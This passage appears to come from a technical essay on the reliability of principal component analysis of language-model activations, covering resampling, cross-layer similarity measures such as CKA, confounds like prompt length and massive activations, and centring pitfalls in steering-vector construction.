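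In the earlier replication, Hollowell instead resampled the 45 emotion words that had human ratings. For Gemma 2 27B, the 95 percent interval for the same correlation ran from 0.48 to 0.80. Resampling stories gave a standard deviation of 0.010 for this model, which implies an interval of about 0.65 to 0.69. The interval was therefore about eight times as wide when words were resampled. The difference was even larger for valence, where resampling words gave an interval of 0.54 to 0.85 and resampling stories gave one only about 0.01 wide.

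Hollowell concludes that the 45 rated words, not the stories, limit every comparison with human ratings. Even the wider interval doesn't include how PC2 changes when the list of words changes, because it comes from resampling the points in a correlation while the components stay fixed. His refits on random subsets of 27 words did include that change, and in those refits PC2 often no longer corresponded to arousal.

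Resampling words can also help compare models. The arousal correlation is 0.168 higher in the largest base model than in the smallest. A test that treats the two correlations as independent gives a p-value of 0.24. But both correlations use the same 45 words, so a word that fits poorly in one model may well fit poorly in the other. When Hollowell used the same resampled words for both models, the standard error fell to about a quarter of its previous value and the p-value fell to about 0.00001.

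He didn't register this analysis in advance, and he points out that it supports a claim about these 45 words, not about emotion words in general. The result also depends on the layer: reading the smallest model one layer later reduces the rise to 0.012 and increases the p-value to 0.50. Resampling measures the uncertainty from the sampled units, so it can't show the effect of a choice that stays the same in every resample, such as the layer.

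### Resampling whole groups

When items come in groups, such as prompts from one template, the researcher should resample whole groups. In the earlier case, 64 prompts came from four templates, with 16 prompts each. If the researcher resamples single prompts, practically every resample contains all four templates and therefore shows any component that separates one template from the others. If the researcher instead draws four templates with replacement and keeps all the prompts of each, any given template is missing from 32 percent of the resamples. The component that separates that template disappears from those resamples, which correctly shows that the component depends on the template.

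Four templates are too few for a useful bootstrap, since there are only 35 different combinations to draw. Leaving out one template at a time and refitting gives four results that are easier to interpret. More templates with fewer prompts in each would be better still.

Hollowell's 12 stories for each emotion on a given topic also form a group, so resampling single stories probably makes the emotion vectors look more accurate than they are. Resampling whole topics, with every emotion's stories on each, would account for this. If the correlation between stories in the same group were 0.2, the standard deviation would be about 1.8 times as large. That would still be far below the uncertainty from the choice of words.

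Hollowell did separate the topics for one test, computing one model's emotion vectors from 50 topics and another model's from the other 50. A linear map between the models still matched most emotions correctly, but a simple count of the words in the stories did about as well. So even after a proper split by topic, the two sides can still have something in common, in this case the vocabulary of each emotion.

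Near-duplicates can also make the two halves agree too closely. Hollowell reports that Gemma's vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.987. If one word goes into each half, the halves share almost the same item. Keeping near-synonyms in the same half prevents this, but the researcher has to decide which words are close enough to count.

The table lists the units that would suit broad claims in the studies from earlier sections.

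| Study | Unit to resample | What stays together |
|---|---|---|
| Guiomar and colleagues | one game | all its rounds, which then go into new averages for the 64 rows |
| Lu and colleagues | one role | both of its vectors |
| Lee and Vijayan | one prompt | all its tokens |
| Hollowell | one emotion word or group of near-synonyms | all its stories |

*DimSteer* is not in the table because all its completions come from one prompt, so resampling them cannot show how the axes would change with a different prompt.

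### Fresh draws

New prompts give a better test than any resampling of old ones. Directions estimated from two independent sets of 64 prompts have an expected cosine of c², where c is now the accuracy of a full set, so the researcher doesn't need the split-half correction. This expected cosine would be 0.91 for the strong direction, 0.49 for the medium one and 0.15 for the weak one. Generating another set of prompts or completions often takes little effort. But the new set must come from the same process as the old one, and agreement between them doesn't show that the direction would hold for prompts from another process.

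When the data have far more rows than columns, principal components computed from fresh draws should agree almost perfectly. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied PCA to susceptibilities, which measure how a part of a model responds to a small change in the training data. The data had a row for each token, with 20,000 tokens sampled from each of several data sets, and a column for each of the eight attention heads in a layer. In the first layer, PC1 had 95.34 percent of the variance, PC2 1.83 percent and PC3 0.73 percent.

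With 20,000 independent rows, the leakage formula gives a mixing of about 0.00006 between PC2 and PC3, so even these small components should be the same in another draw of tokens. A low variance share is therefore not a problem by itself when there are enough rows.

Drawing new tokens would not reveal error that comes from sampling the model's weights. Baker and colleagues estimate each susceptibility by sampling many slightly altered versions of those weights. If every draw of tokens uses the same altered weights, any error they introduce will be the same each time. A researcher would have to sample the weights again as well to test for it.

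### Randomness in the solver

Two runs on identical data can also differ if the software uses a randomised solver. The Python library scikit-learn uses one by default to compute the first ten components of a matrix of 64 prompts and 4,096 coordinates.

Such a solver starts from random directions and multiplies them by the data matrix several times, which strengthens the components with large eigenvalues. The largest noise component has an eigenvalue of 81. The strong direction has an eigenvalue of 705, so four rounds amplify it about 17,000 times as much as that noise component. The weak direction, with an eigenvalue of 85, is amplified only about 1.24 times as much, so the solver may return a different mixture of it and noise on each run.

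Fixing the random seed makes a randomized solver's result repeatable but no more accurate. With so few prompts, there is no reason to accept this error, because an exact solver takes only a fraction of a second on a 64 × 64 problem.

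## What does agreement across layers show?

A component that looks much the same at several layers does not depend on which layer the researcher chose. Comparing layers can expose claims that hold at only one layer, and it takes little extra compute because one run of the model produces activation vectors at all of them. But it can't replace a test on new prompts, because every layer processes the same prompts and the component may still depend on them.

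### Four ways to compare layers

All layers of the residual stream share the same coordinates, so a researcher can fit PC1 separately at layers 20 and 24 and take the cosine between the two directions. If the cosine is high, one vector would work at both layers, for instance for steering. A low cosine is harder to interpret, because the later layer may encode the same information along a different direction.

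Correlating the prompts' scores avoids this difficulty. If PC1 orders the prompts the same way at both layers, it separates the same prompts, even if its direction differs between layers. Comparing scores doesn't require shared coordinates, so this also works between different models. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so the researcher has to ignore the sign of the correlation or orient the components by the same rule at every layer.

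The other two methods compare the whole arrangement of items instead of single components. In representational similarity analysis, the researcher builds an n × n table for each layer containing the similarity of every pair of items, usually measured as a cosine. The agreement between two tables is the correlation or cosine between their entries.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does nearly the same with dot products. Let X and Y be the centred matrices for two layers, with the same prompts in the same rows. Linear CKA is

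CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ are the tables of dot products between items, the same number is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

which is the cosine between the two tables. It is 1 if the arrangements are identical up to rotation and overall scale.

CKA weights each component by the square of its eigenvalue, so the largest components get most of the weight. Hollowell reports a participation ratio of 8.39 for the emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B. Together with the variance shares, this implies that PC1 has about 60 percent of the weight, PC2 15 percent and PC3 11 percent. If PC2 and PC3 changed places between two layers and nothing else changed, CKA would still be 0.997, so two layers can have a CKA this high even when their PC2s are completely different.

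### Why layers share sampling error

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so chance patterns in the sample carry over from one layer to the next. Hollowell measured the average length of the residual-stream vector in Gemma 2 27B as about 3,300 at layer 12 and 19,400 at layer 31, or growth of about 10 percent per layer. At that growth rate, even if each layer's output were at right angles to the vector it was added to, the vectors at neighbouring layers would have a cosine of about 0.91.

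Direct inheritance matters less between layers that are farther apart. The vector from layer 12 would make up only about 17 percent of the length of the vector at layer 31. But the layers in between compute their outputs from the same text, so a long cooking prompt with a French word in it could still mix the same three effects into PC2 at layer 31.

The spiked model shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the true direction is the same at two layers, the squared cosine between PC1 and that direction is c² at each, and the noise in each prompt's vector has correlation ρ between the layers. The cosine between the two PC1s is then about

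c² + (1 − c²)ρ.

For the medium direction and 64 prompts, c² is 0.49. With ρ = 0.9, PC1 at the two layers would have a cosine of 0.95, compared with 0.49 for PC1s from two separate sets of prompts at one layer. The cross-layer cosine is higher because the two layers share most of their noise, not because PC1 is accurate.

Hollowell's study shows how much agreement the texts alone can produce. He built emotion vectors from Gemma's embedding table, which assigns each token a fixed vector before any layer runs. He averaged these vectors over each story's tokens, so the result reflects only which words the story contains. The resulting emotion similarities had an agreement of 0.882 with those at layer 31, compared with an average of 0.887 for the first twelve layers. Nearly all the agreement between early layers and layer 31 could therefore come from the stories' vocabulary.

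### Measures that are high for unrelated data

Some similarity measures are high even when two data sets have nothing in common. Canonical correlation analysis is the extreme case. It takes a weighted sum of the coordinates at each of two layers, with the weights chosen to make the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across prompts. With 64 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, a weighted sum can match any 64 values that average zero, so the correlation is exactly 1 even if one of the data sets is random numbers.

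Simon Kornblith and colleagues proved in 2019 that the problem is more general. When there are at least as many coordinates as items, a measure that stays the same under every invertible linear change of coordinates cannot distinguish one data set from another. They proposed CKA for neural networks instead, because it stays the same under rotations and overall scaling, but other linear changes can alter it. Reducing each layer to its leading components before computing canonical correlations helps only partly. With 20 components from each of two unrelated sets of 64 vectors, the largest canonical correlation would still be about 0.9.

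CKA, which compares two layers' tables of similarities between prompts, has a milder form of the same problem. For two unrelated sets of white noise with n prompts and d coordinates, its expected value is about d/(d + n), which is 0.98 for 64 prompts and 4,096 coordinates. As with the participation ratio, the bias comes from comparing each prompt with itself. This puts large positive numbers on the diagonals of both tables, so the tables look alike whatever the data.

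Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe showed in 2024 that this also affects real recordings. They used brain scans and magnetic recordings of people looking at images. These data also have many more measurements than items. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the images hardly changed the uncorrected CKA, but debiased CKA distinguished real responses from shuffled ones.

Debiased CKA leaves out the self-comparisons. Set the diagonals of K and L to zero, and let kᵢ and lᵢ be the sums of row i in the resulting tables. Then compute

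H(K, L) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σ kᵢ)(Σ lᵢ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2).

The second and third terms correct for the centring. The debiased measure is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). For the two unrelated sets of noise, it would typically be within about 0.02 of zero, and it can be slightly negative.

A researcher can also estimate how much the bias matters in a given data set by shuffling the items at one layer. For n items, the average uncorrected CKA after shuffling is √(D₁D₂)/(n − 1), where D₁ and D₂ are the two layers' uncorrected participation ratios. With 171 emotions and a participation ratio of 8.4 at both layers, this average is only about 0.05. Hollowell's similarity tables use cosines instead of dot products, but the same reasoning suggests that bias explains very little of their agreement.

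Debiasing doesn't remove the error that layers share, though. In white noise with a correlation of 0.9 between layers, the dot products between different prompts have a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81. Debiased CKA would therefore be about 0.81 for two layers that contain no structure. The layers are related, but only through the random noise they share in this sample.

### What a layer sweep catches

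Comparing layers shows whether a claim depends on the choice of layer. Hollowell repeated his analysis at all 46 layers of Gemma 2 27B. The table gives averages over groups of layers, and the arousal figures before layer 27 are given without regard to sign.

| Layers | Agreement with similarity table at layer 31 | Ten nearest neighbours shared with layer 31 | PC1 with valence | PC2 with arousal |
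|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 0.882 | not reported | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 0–11 | 0.887 | 6.9 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 12–21 | 0.898 | 7.1 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 22–26 | 0.978 | 8.8 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 9.8 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 9.6 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 | 8.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The geometry hardly changes from layer 27 to layer 34, and PC1 tracks valence throughout. Any layer in this range would have supported the same claim about valence.

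Arousal is much less stable. With one sign rule for all layers, its correlation with PC2 is −0.28 at layer 10, rises to 0.47 at layer 17, and falls to −0.41 at layer 26. It is consistently positive only from layer 27 on, reaching 0.67 at layer 31 and a peak of 0.74 at layer 38. This instability is hard to see in the similarity tables, where layers 22 to 26 have an average similarity of 0.978 to layer 31. At layer 26, PC2 and PC3 together have a multiple correlation of 0.71 with arousal, so most of the information is in those two components, but PC2 alone doesn't capture it.

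The sweep used the same 171 words at every layer, so it could not show the effect of changing the word list. Layer 31 is in the middle of the range where the tables agree at 0.999, but when Hollowell refitted that layer's components on only 27 words, arousal usually moved off PC2.

In the 2B base model, the arousal correlation jumps from 0.499 at layer 17 to 0.656 at layer 18, a difference of more than seven times the standard deviation Hollowell found by resampling the stories. He had decided in advance to read each model two-thirds of the way through, which is 17.33 for a model with 26 layers, so he rounded down to layer 17. He suggests scoring arousal over a range of layers in future, so that rounding can't decide the result.

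A single layer can also shift an average over layers enough to suggest an effect. Hollowell correlated the similarity tables of seven layers from the second half of each model. The average correlation was 0.949 in the 27B base model and 0.992 or 0.993 in the other five models, which looked like an effect of both size and instruction tuning. Without the final layer, the average for the 27B base model rose to 0.994 and both apparent effects disappeared. The final layer diverged again when he extracted the activations twice more, so the divergence is a real property of the model, but it is limited to that layer. He recommends repeating such comparisons with one layer left out at a time.

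### Two other studies of emotion across layers

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, compared layers in two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They had each model write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, then ran both models on both sets of stories. They measured how well PC1 tracked valence at each layer, using CKA to compare the layers' overall arrangements.

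In Gemma-4-E4B, PC1's correlation with valence fell from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17 when the model read its own stories. When it read Apertus's stories, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.13 between the same layers. Yet CKA was at least 0.73 between every pair of layers. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the valence information but no longer holds it along PC1. This is plausible, since a change in the order of components would have this effect, but CKA alone can't confirm it. Predicting the valence ratings from several components at each layer would be a more direct test. Van der Ben and colleagues also don't mention correcting CKA for bias, so part of the 0.73 may be an artefact.

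Apertus showed the opposite pattern. PC1 was almost uncorrelated with valence in the first half of the model, and the correlation then rose above 0.7. CKA was close to 1 among layers 2 to 11, possibly because of one very strong component rather than a stable emotion geometry. With Gemma's stories, PC1's correlation with valence stayed between 0.089 and 0.092 over those layers, which suggests that such a component passed through them almost unchanged. It could keep CKA near 1 by itself, even if the rest of the geometry changed.

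Using two sets of stories makes this study more informative than a layer sweep on one set. PC1 lost its relation to valence at the same layer of Gemma-4-E4B with both sets, so the change is unlikely to be due to the particular texts. The correlation between PC2 and arousal did depend on the texts. Its highest value in either model was 0.45 with Gemma's stories and 0.21 with Apertus's. Both sets covered the same emotion words, so neither result shows what would happen with a different list.

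In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) took neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions and ran PCA on the sentence vectors at each layer. They ranked the nine emotion categories by their average score on each component, then calculated how well the rankings agreed between layers. The average rank correlation was 0.87 for PC1, 0.83 for PC2 and 0.80 for PC3 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.76, 0.70 and 0.69 in the base version of OLMo 2.

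These figures are well above the average correlation of almost 0.3 that random rankings of nine categories would produce. That baseline isn't zero because Reichman and colleagues flipped the signs of components where necessary to make them consistent. In four of the five models they tested, agreement fell from PC1 to PC3, as expected if higher-numbered components mix more easily. But each layer received the same sentences, so the rankings show consistency across layers, not across samples. Reichman and colleagues also interpret PC4, not PC2, as a possible arousal axis, which is another reason for caution about arousal's place in the order.

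### Components fitted to a path through the layers

Some analyses use layers as the rows for PCA. A researcher might record one prompt's vector at each of 32 layers, run PCA on the 32 vectors, and plot the path from the first layer to the last. A random walk would produce a PC1 that rises steadily with depth and a PC2 that peaks in the middle and falls back, so seeing this pattern in a model doesn't show that one process builds up through the layers and another is active halfway.

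In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step. Random steps in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so all such walks have nearly the same shape apart from rotation. In 2018, Joseph Antognini and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who were studying how a network's weights move during training, worked out what PCA does to this shape. In a long walk, the scores on component k follow a cosine wave,

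score at step t ∝ cos(πkt/T),

where T is the number of steps. Its share of the variance is about 6/(π²k²). PC1 therefore moves steadily from one end to the other, while PC2 turns back once and PC3 twice. Plotting PC2 against PC1 gives a parabola, and other pairs of components give similarly regular patterns known as Lissajous curves.

In a random walk of only 32 points, the first three components would still have 61, 15 and 7 percent of the variance. The residual stream is also a running sum, so a high variance share and a smooth curve are not evidence of an organised process. The outputs of a trained model are not random, but the curve can't show that.

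The position of PC2's peak also needs a baseline. If later layers add longer vectors, as the growth in Gemma suggests, a random walk's PC2 will peak more than halfway through the layers. Simulating random steps with the same lengths as the real ones shows where the peak would occur by chance. The peak may still coincide with a real change in the model's processing, but showing this requires separate evidence.

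A researcher can test for agreement by fixing the directions from one set of prompts and projecting the paths of new prompts onto them. If the steps were random for each prompt, the new paths would hardly move along the old directions. The researcher should also subtract the average path of the first set from all the paths, because otherwise any offset that a layer adds to every prompt would look like agreement. Refitting the components on the new prompts doesn't help, because every random walk gives the same kind of curve.

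### Testing on new prompts at another layer

A stronger design changes the prompts and the layer together:

1. Split the prompts into two random halves, A and B, keeping related prompts in the same half.
2. Fit the component on each half at layer 20 and at layer 24.
3. Take the cosine between the component from half A at layer 20 and the one from half B at layer 24. Do the same with the halves exchanged, and average the two absolute values.
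4. Take the ordinary split-half cosine at each layer.

The crossed cosine in step 3 is low if the direction changes between layers or if the sample is too small. The split-half cosines separate these two explanations. If r₂₀ and r₂₄ are the split-half cosines and r is the crossed one, the cosine between the true directions at the two layers is approximately

r / √(r₂₀ · r₂₄).

Psychologists use the same correction to estimate how two traits are related when their tests are unreliable.

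Suppose the medium direction turns by 60 degrees between the two layers, so the true cosine is 0.5, and the noise correlation is again 0.9. With 32 prompts in each half, the split-half cosine is 0.32 at both layers. Comparing the layers on the same 32 prompts would give about 0.77, which looks fairly good. The crossed cosine would be 0.16, and dividing it by 0.32 gives the correct value of 0.5. This correction becomes unreliable when the split-half cosines are close to zero, because it then divides one small, uncertain number by another.

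If the claim is about how a component orders prompts, testing its scores is less demanding. The researcher fits the direction on half A at layer 20, uses it to score half B at layer 24, and compares the scores with labels or human ratings. With 32 prompts, only about a third of the medium direction's PC1 is signal. But if the true direction is the same at both layers, PC1's scores for new prompts would still have a correlation of about 0.98 with their true positions, because each new prompt has little noise along any single direction.

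For emotion words, this means dividing the words between the halves. Splitting the 45 words with 1977 ratings would leave about 22 in each half, and a true correlation of 0.67 would have a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.85. A newer set of ratings, also used by Hollowell, covers 161 of the 171 words, or about 80 per half. But even with 85 words in each half, the leakage formula gives 0.58 between PC2 and PC3, so the crossed test would have to compare the plane spanned by these two components instead of the arousal axis alone.

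## Can a leading component be stable and still mislead?

A component can appear in every new set of prompts and still not represent what the researcher says it does. Resampling, fresh draws of prompts and cross-layer checks show whether the same procedure gives the same direction again, but a flaw in the procedure will usually affect every repetition.

Suppose a researcher looks for formality with 64 prompts, and the formal ones happen to be twice as long as the informal ones. PC1 may then follow length. New prompts written in the same way will have the same imbalance, so they will give the same PC1, and so will the neighbouring layers. Psychologists would call this measurement reliable but not valid. Adding more prompts of the same kind makes it more reliable but not more valid.

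### The average vector as first component

The simplest case is when the researcher forgets to centre the data. PCA then works on the average of xxᵀ over the items, which is the covariance matrix plus μμᵀ, where μ is the average vector. The extra term adds ‖μ‖² along μ. If ‖μ‖² is much larger than the covariance matrix's first eigenvalue, the first component points almost along μ.

Wang, Dong and Shang (2021), in *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?*, found that the first component of a sentence's token vectors is close to their average in older models such as BERT and RoBERTa. They compared the two for 4,000 sentences from each of three collections, and in BERT the absolute cosine averaged 0.999. Their calculation subtracts the mean of each vector's own coordinates but not the average over tokens, so μ stays in the data. By their estimates, the dot product of two different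 BERT tokens is about 0.11 per coordinate, compared with 0.286 for a token with itself. For a sentence of 50 tokens, that gives the first component 40 percent of the total and each of the others little more than 1 percent.

The match was just as close when they mixed tokens from unrelated sentences. The match also held in the last few layers of models with random weights, so this very stable component does not reflect what a text means. The component is easy to recognise, because all the items usually have scores of the same sign and it has a cosine near 1 with the average vector. Subtracting the average over items removes it. PCA routines normally do this, but many routines for singular value decomposition don't.

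### Tokens with very large activations

Massive activations can still be a problem after centring, which removes only what all items share equally. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) finds them in a few fixed coordinates and at particular tokens. In LLaMA 2 7B, they occur in two coordinates, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. In Qwen3-4B, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the affected token's vector has nearly the same direction for different inputs and hardly changes in the following layers. A component along that direction would therefore do well on almost any stability check.

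Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, points out that massive activations contribute little variance because they are roughly constant across inputs. That holds if every item contains the same amount of them, but averaging over tokens can make the amounts differ. In the running example, the noise variance is 1 in each direction. Suppose the first token of every prompt has an extra value of 5,000 along one fixed direction. Averaging over tokens reduces this to 100 for a prompt of 50 tokens and to 33 for one of 150. If prompt lengths vary evenly over that range, the variance along the direction is about 320, five times the extra variance of the medium direction (64). PC1 then reflects prompt length, and the PC1s from two halves of 32 prompts would have a cosine of about 0.71, compared with 0.32 for the medium direction.

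Punctuation can have the same effect. A prompt with a full stop has twice as many massive activations in LLaMA 2 7B as one without. Reading only the last token doesn't always help either, because the last token of a one-sentence prompt may be its first full stop. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral 7B has its massive activations at the first full stop, but they move to the special beginning-of-sequence token if the prompt starts with one. Two researchers using the same model and prompts could therefore get different first components because only one of them added that token.

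Correlating the scores with the number of tokens and full stops can reveal the problem, as can checking the component's largest coordinates. If one or two coordinates make up most of its squared length, a massive activation is the likely cause. The remedy is to start every prompt with the same special token and leave the affected tokens out of the average. Hollowell's averages start at the fiftieth token, which excludes the starting token and usually the first full stop.

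### Length, wording and templates

Ordinary differences between prompts, such as topic, style or length, can also dominate the variance. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that even the difference between the averages of two labelled groups can include these if the data set doesn't balance them. PCA is more prone to this problem because it doesn't use labels to find the concept.

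The best protection is to vary the suspected causes independently of the concept. One of Guda's prompt sets does this with 14 questions, each in 16 versions. The versions combine two wordings of the question, two ways of restricting the answer, the presence or absence of a cluttered introduction, and two output instructions. Each factor splits the 224 prompts into two equal groups. If the groups' average scores on a component differ by D, the factor explains a share of the variance in those scores equal to (D/2)² divided by their total variance.

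The components still need careful naming. Guda says that, on these prompts, the leading group of components tracks surface form and the next group tracks which question the prompt contains. But at the next-to-last layer, the leading group separated the questions better than the next group did in nine of the ten instruction-tuned models.

A researcher with an existing prompt set can subtract the part of each vector that is predictable from prompt length, then rerun PCA. This also removes part of anything correlated with length. If formality and length have a correlation of 0.8, only 36 percent of the variance in formality remains. If the prompts come from several templates, subtracting each template's average removes the average differences between templates, but not differences in how the templates affect the concept. If the component disappears after either step, the researcher no longer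 has evidence that it represents the concept, but hasn't shown that the concept is absent.

### The mix of items

The order of components also depends on how many prompts of each kind the researcher includes. Suppose a fraction p of the prompts has some property, and that property shifts the activation vector by a distance Δ. The variance from the property is p(1 − p)Δ². This is 0.25Δ² if half of the prompts are questions, but only 0.03Δ² if 2 of 64 are. The same feature could therefore be PC1 in one study and a much lower component in another, and both results could be repeatable.

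The kind of prompt also affects how many directions appear to matter. Guda measured the participation ratio of the leading group of components in the same ten models with two prompt sets. The ratio averaged about 4 for the 224 questions with one-token answers and about 14 for 96 story openings. The story set had fewer prompts, which biases the ratio downwards, so sample size can't explain the increase.

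A researcher can check for this by refitting with different proportions of items, or by giving the rarer items more weight. If PC1 changes, the researcher should report the mix of items along with any claim about rank. Setting a rule for choosing items before running the model also prevents the researcher from adjusting the list until the expected axis comes first.

### What cleaning changes

The emotion studies remove directions that are common in neutral text before running PCA. Hollowell's six-model study shows how much this can matter for vectors built from the embedding table alone. It removes the top three components of the neutral dialogues. The correlations with human ratings in the results table are for the base models, and the instruction-tuned models gave very similar values.

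| Gemma 2 model | PC1 with valence, raw | PC1 with valence, cleaned | PC2 with arousal, raw | PC2 with arousal, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 9B | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 27B | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

The embedding tables of the two smaller models contain information about valence, but other directions have more variance, so a researcher who looked only at the raw PC1 might conclude that the information was absent. After cleaning, the correlation with valence is about 0.5. Hollowell thinks the other directions most likely reflect word frequency, length and formatting, though he did not measure what they contain. He also does not settle why the raw correlation is already substantial in the 27B models. The unwanted directions may be weaker there, or valence may account for more of the variance.

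But cleaning is a choice, and it weakened the arousal result in every model. In the two 9B models, the raw arousal correlations of 0.32 and 0.33 would be significant at the 5 percent level in an ordinary test with 45 words, while the cleaned ones would not. Perhaps agitated stories contain more exclamation marks or shorter sentences, so removing formatting also removes some arousal. Or cleaning may simply change which direction ranks second. We can't tell from the correlations which explanation is right, so a higher correlation with valence is not enough to show that the cleaned vectors are the right ones.

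It is safer to decide how much to remove before looking at the ratings, and then report results for both the cleaned and the raw vectors. Some conclusions will hold for both. Hollowell found that PC1's share of the variance at the main analysis layer was lower in the largest base model than in the smallest. The difference was 4.9 percentage points with cleaned vectors and 4.8 with raw ones, so cleaning did not produce that trend.

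### When centring removes the concept

Centring is usually right for a set of separate prompts, but it can be a mistake for differences between paired prompts. Researchers often build such pairs to find a steering vector, which is a direction used to steer a model. Each pair has a positive prompt that expresses a concept and a negative one that doesn't. Centring subtracts the average of the differences, which is itself an estimate of the concept.

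*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) describes an ideal case in which every pair differs by the same vector. The average difference recovers that vector exactly, but there is no first principal component because the differences have no variance.

The practitioner bamdad, in *Two bugs in repeng*, reports a case from repeng, a library for making steering vectors. The positive prompt was always "Tell me about oceans.", while the negative prompts used a list of baseline words. Let p be the activation vector of the positive prompt and nᵢ that of the i-th negative one. The differences and their average are

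δᵢ = p − nᵢ and δ̄ = p − n̄.

PCA subtracts the average, which leaves

δᵢ − δ̄ = n̄ − nᵢ.

The positive prompt cancels out, so the result depends only on how the baseline words differ from one another. Consistent with the algebra, bamdad found an absolute cosine of 1.000 between the supposed ocean direction and PC1 of the negative prompts alone, at every layer.

The split-half agreement of this direction was about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the difference of means. The low agreement was a useful warning, but a different word list could have hidden the error. If half of the baseline words were animals and half were tools, PC1 would probably separate animals from tools. Split-half agreement would then be high, even though the direction had nothing to do with oceans.

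The figure of 0.98 should also be interpreted cautiously, because both halves contain the same positive prompt. Even in white noise with no concept, splitting 64 negative prompts between the halves would give differences of means with a cosine of 1/(1 + 1/32), or about 0.97. The algebra shows that the difference of means keeps the concept, but the high agreement doesn't show that it has isolated oceans from everything else about that prompt. Dividing several differently worded positive prompts between the halves would be a fairer test.

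This is one practitioner's report, and it covers only contrasts with a constant positive prompt. bamdad makes no claim about repeng's normal use, in which the positive prompts vary as well. (The same post reports an unseeded randomised solver in the library.)

Two changes to the procedure keep PCA's centring step from subtracting the concept. The steering toolkit *EasySteer* (2025) offers the option of subtracting each pair's midpoint from both members. This leaves δᵢ/2 and −δᵢ/2, which average to zero, so centring removes nothing more. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by a random +1 or −1 before running PCA, which has nearly the same effect.

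Neither change guarantees that the concept will be PC1. Suppose the pairs differ by 3 on average along the concept, and the differences have a variance of 4 along an unrelated topic direction. Ordinary PCA on the differences would return the topic. With random signs, the variance along the concept is about 3² = 9, so the concept becomes PC1. If the average difference were 1.5, that variance would be only about 2.25, and the topic would still be PC1. *EasySteer* also flips the component if necessary so that positive examples score higher on average. This gives even an unrelated direction a "positive" end, so the sign isn't evidence that PCA has found the concept.

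With pairs in which both members vary, centring may remove only part of the concept. In *HeadEdit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared good and bad completions of the same prompts in a task about when to call an external tool. The first eight centred components contained 80 percent of the average difference's squared length for Gemma 3 4B, 62 percent for Qwen3-4B and 43 percent for Llama 3.2 3B. Eight random directions would contain less than 1 percent, so the components recovered much of the average difference, but more than half was missing in Llama. Replacing one of the eight with the average difference raised the accuracy of Llama's decisions about tool use from 65.6 to 66.8 percent. The researchers tried this only for Llama on that task and don't claim that other models need it.

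He and colleagues normally centre the differences because the average difference also contains any format or tone that all the good completions share. Their comparison of steering methods suggests that neither choice is always better. They tested both methods with the same pairs, candidate layers and strengths. Steering with the average difference was more accurate than steering with PC1 of the centred differences in five of nine combinations of model and task, less accurate in three, and tied in one. The two largest gaps were about 6 percentage points, both in favour of the average difference. Anyone running PCA on pairs should report the cosine of the average difference with PC1, and with PC1 of the negative prompts alone.

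### Variance and function

Even a correctly named component may have little effect on the model's output. The effect depends on both the component's variance and how strongly later layers respond to it. If one direction has a standard deviation of 10 and the output changes by 0.1 per unit along it, typical variation in that direction changes the output by 1. A second direction with a standard deviation of 1 and a response of 2 per unit changes the output by 2, although it has only a hundredth of the variance.

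Guda compared the main variance axes with the prediction direction, which is the vector the model uses to score the token it currently rates most likely. The angle between them, averaged over layers and ten instruction-tuned models, was 84 to 87 degrees on three prompt sets. At the final layer it was 73 to 82 degrees. A researcher who kept only the leading components would therefore lose nearly all of the prediction direction.

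Guda interprets the near-right angle as a way for models to keep other computation from disturbing the prediction. The angle alone is weak evidence for that, because a random direction would typically be about 87 degrees away from 12 axes in 4,096 dimensions. Guda did not run a control with random directions. The measurement does show that variance does not reliably indicate where the prediction direction lies.

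The experiments that changed activations give more direct evidence about function, and they show that high-variance directions can matter a great deal. During text generation, Guda repeatedly rotated the model's activations within selected groups of directions. Rotating the 12 leading variance directions that remained after removing the prediction direction changed the first generated token in 64 percent of prompts. Only 2 percent of the classified outputs stayed essentially the same, compared with 67 percent when rotating 12 random directions.

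But the directions with the most damaging effect were not among those with the highest variance between prompts. Guda ran a separate PCA on how the low-variance remainder changed from one token to the next, then rotated the main directions of that change, 64 of them in most models. This made 92 percent of the classified outputs incoherent. Rotating the 12 leading directions made only 6 percent incoherent, and rotating about 45 directions with the next-highest variance between prompts made 9 percent incoherent, so the number of directions can't explain the difference. An analysis with one vector per prompt can't measure change between tokens.

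Low-variance directions also mattered in a small experiment with Llama 3 8B. In *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tailcalled (2024) took the activations for one short text and restricted each layer's output to the largest singular directions of those activations. It took 1,886 of the 4,096 directions to restore the text's original probability. In the post, tailcalled calls this a null result from a few days' work and asks whether ordering directions by their effect on the probabilities would have been better.

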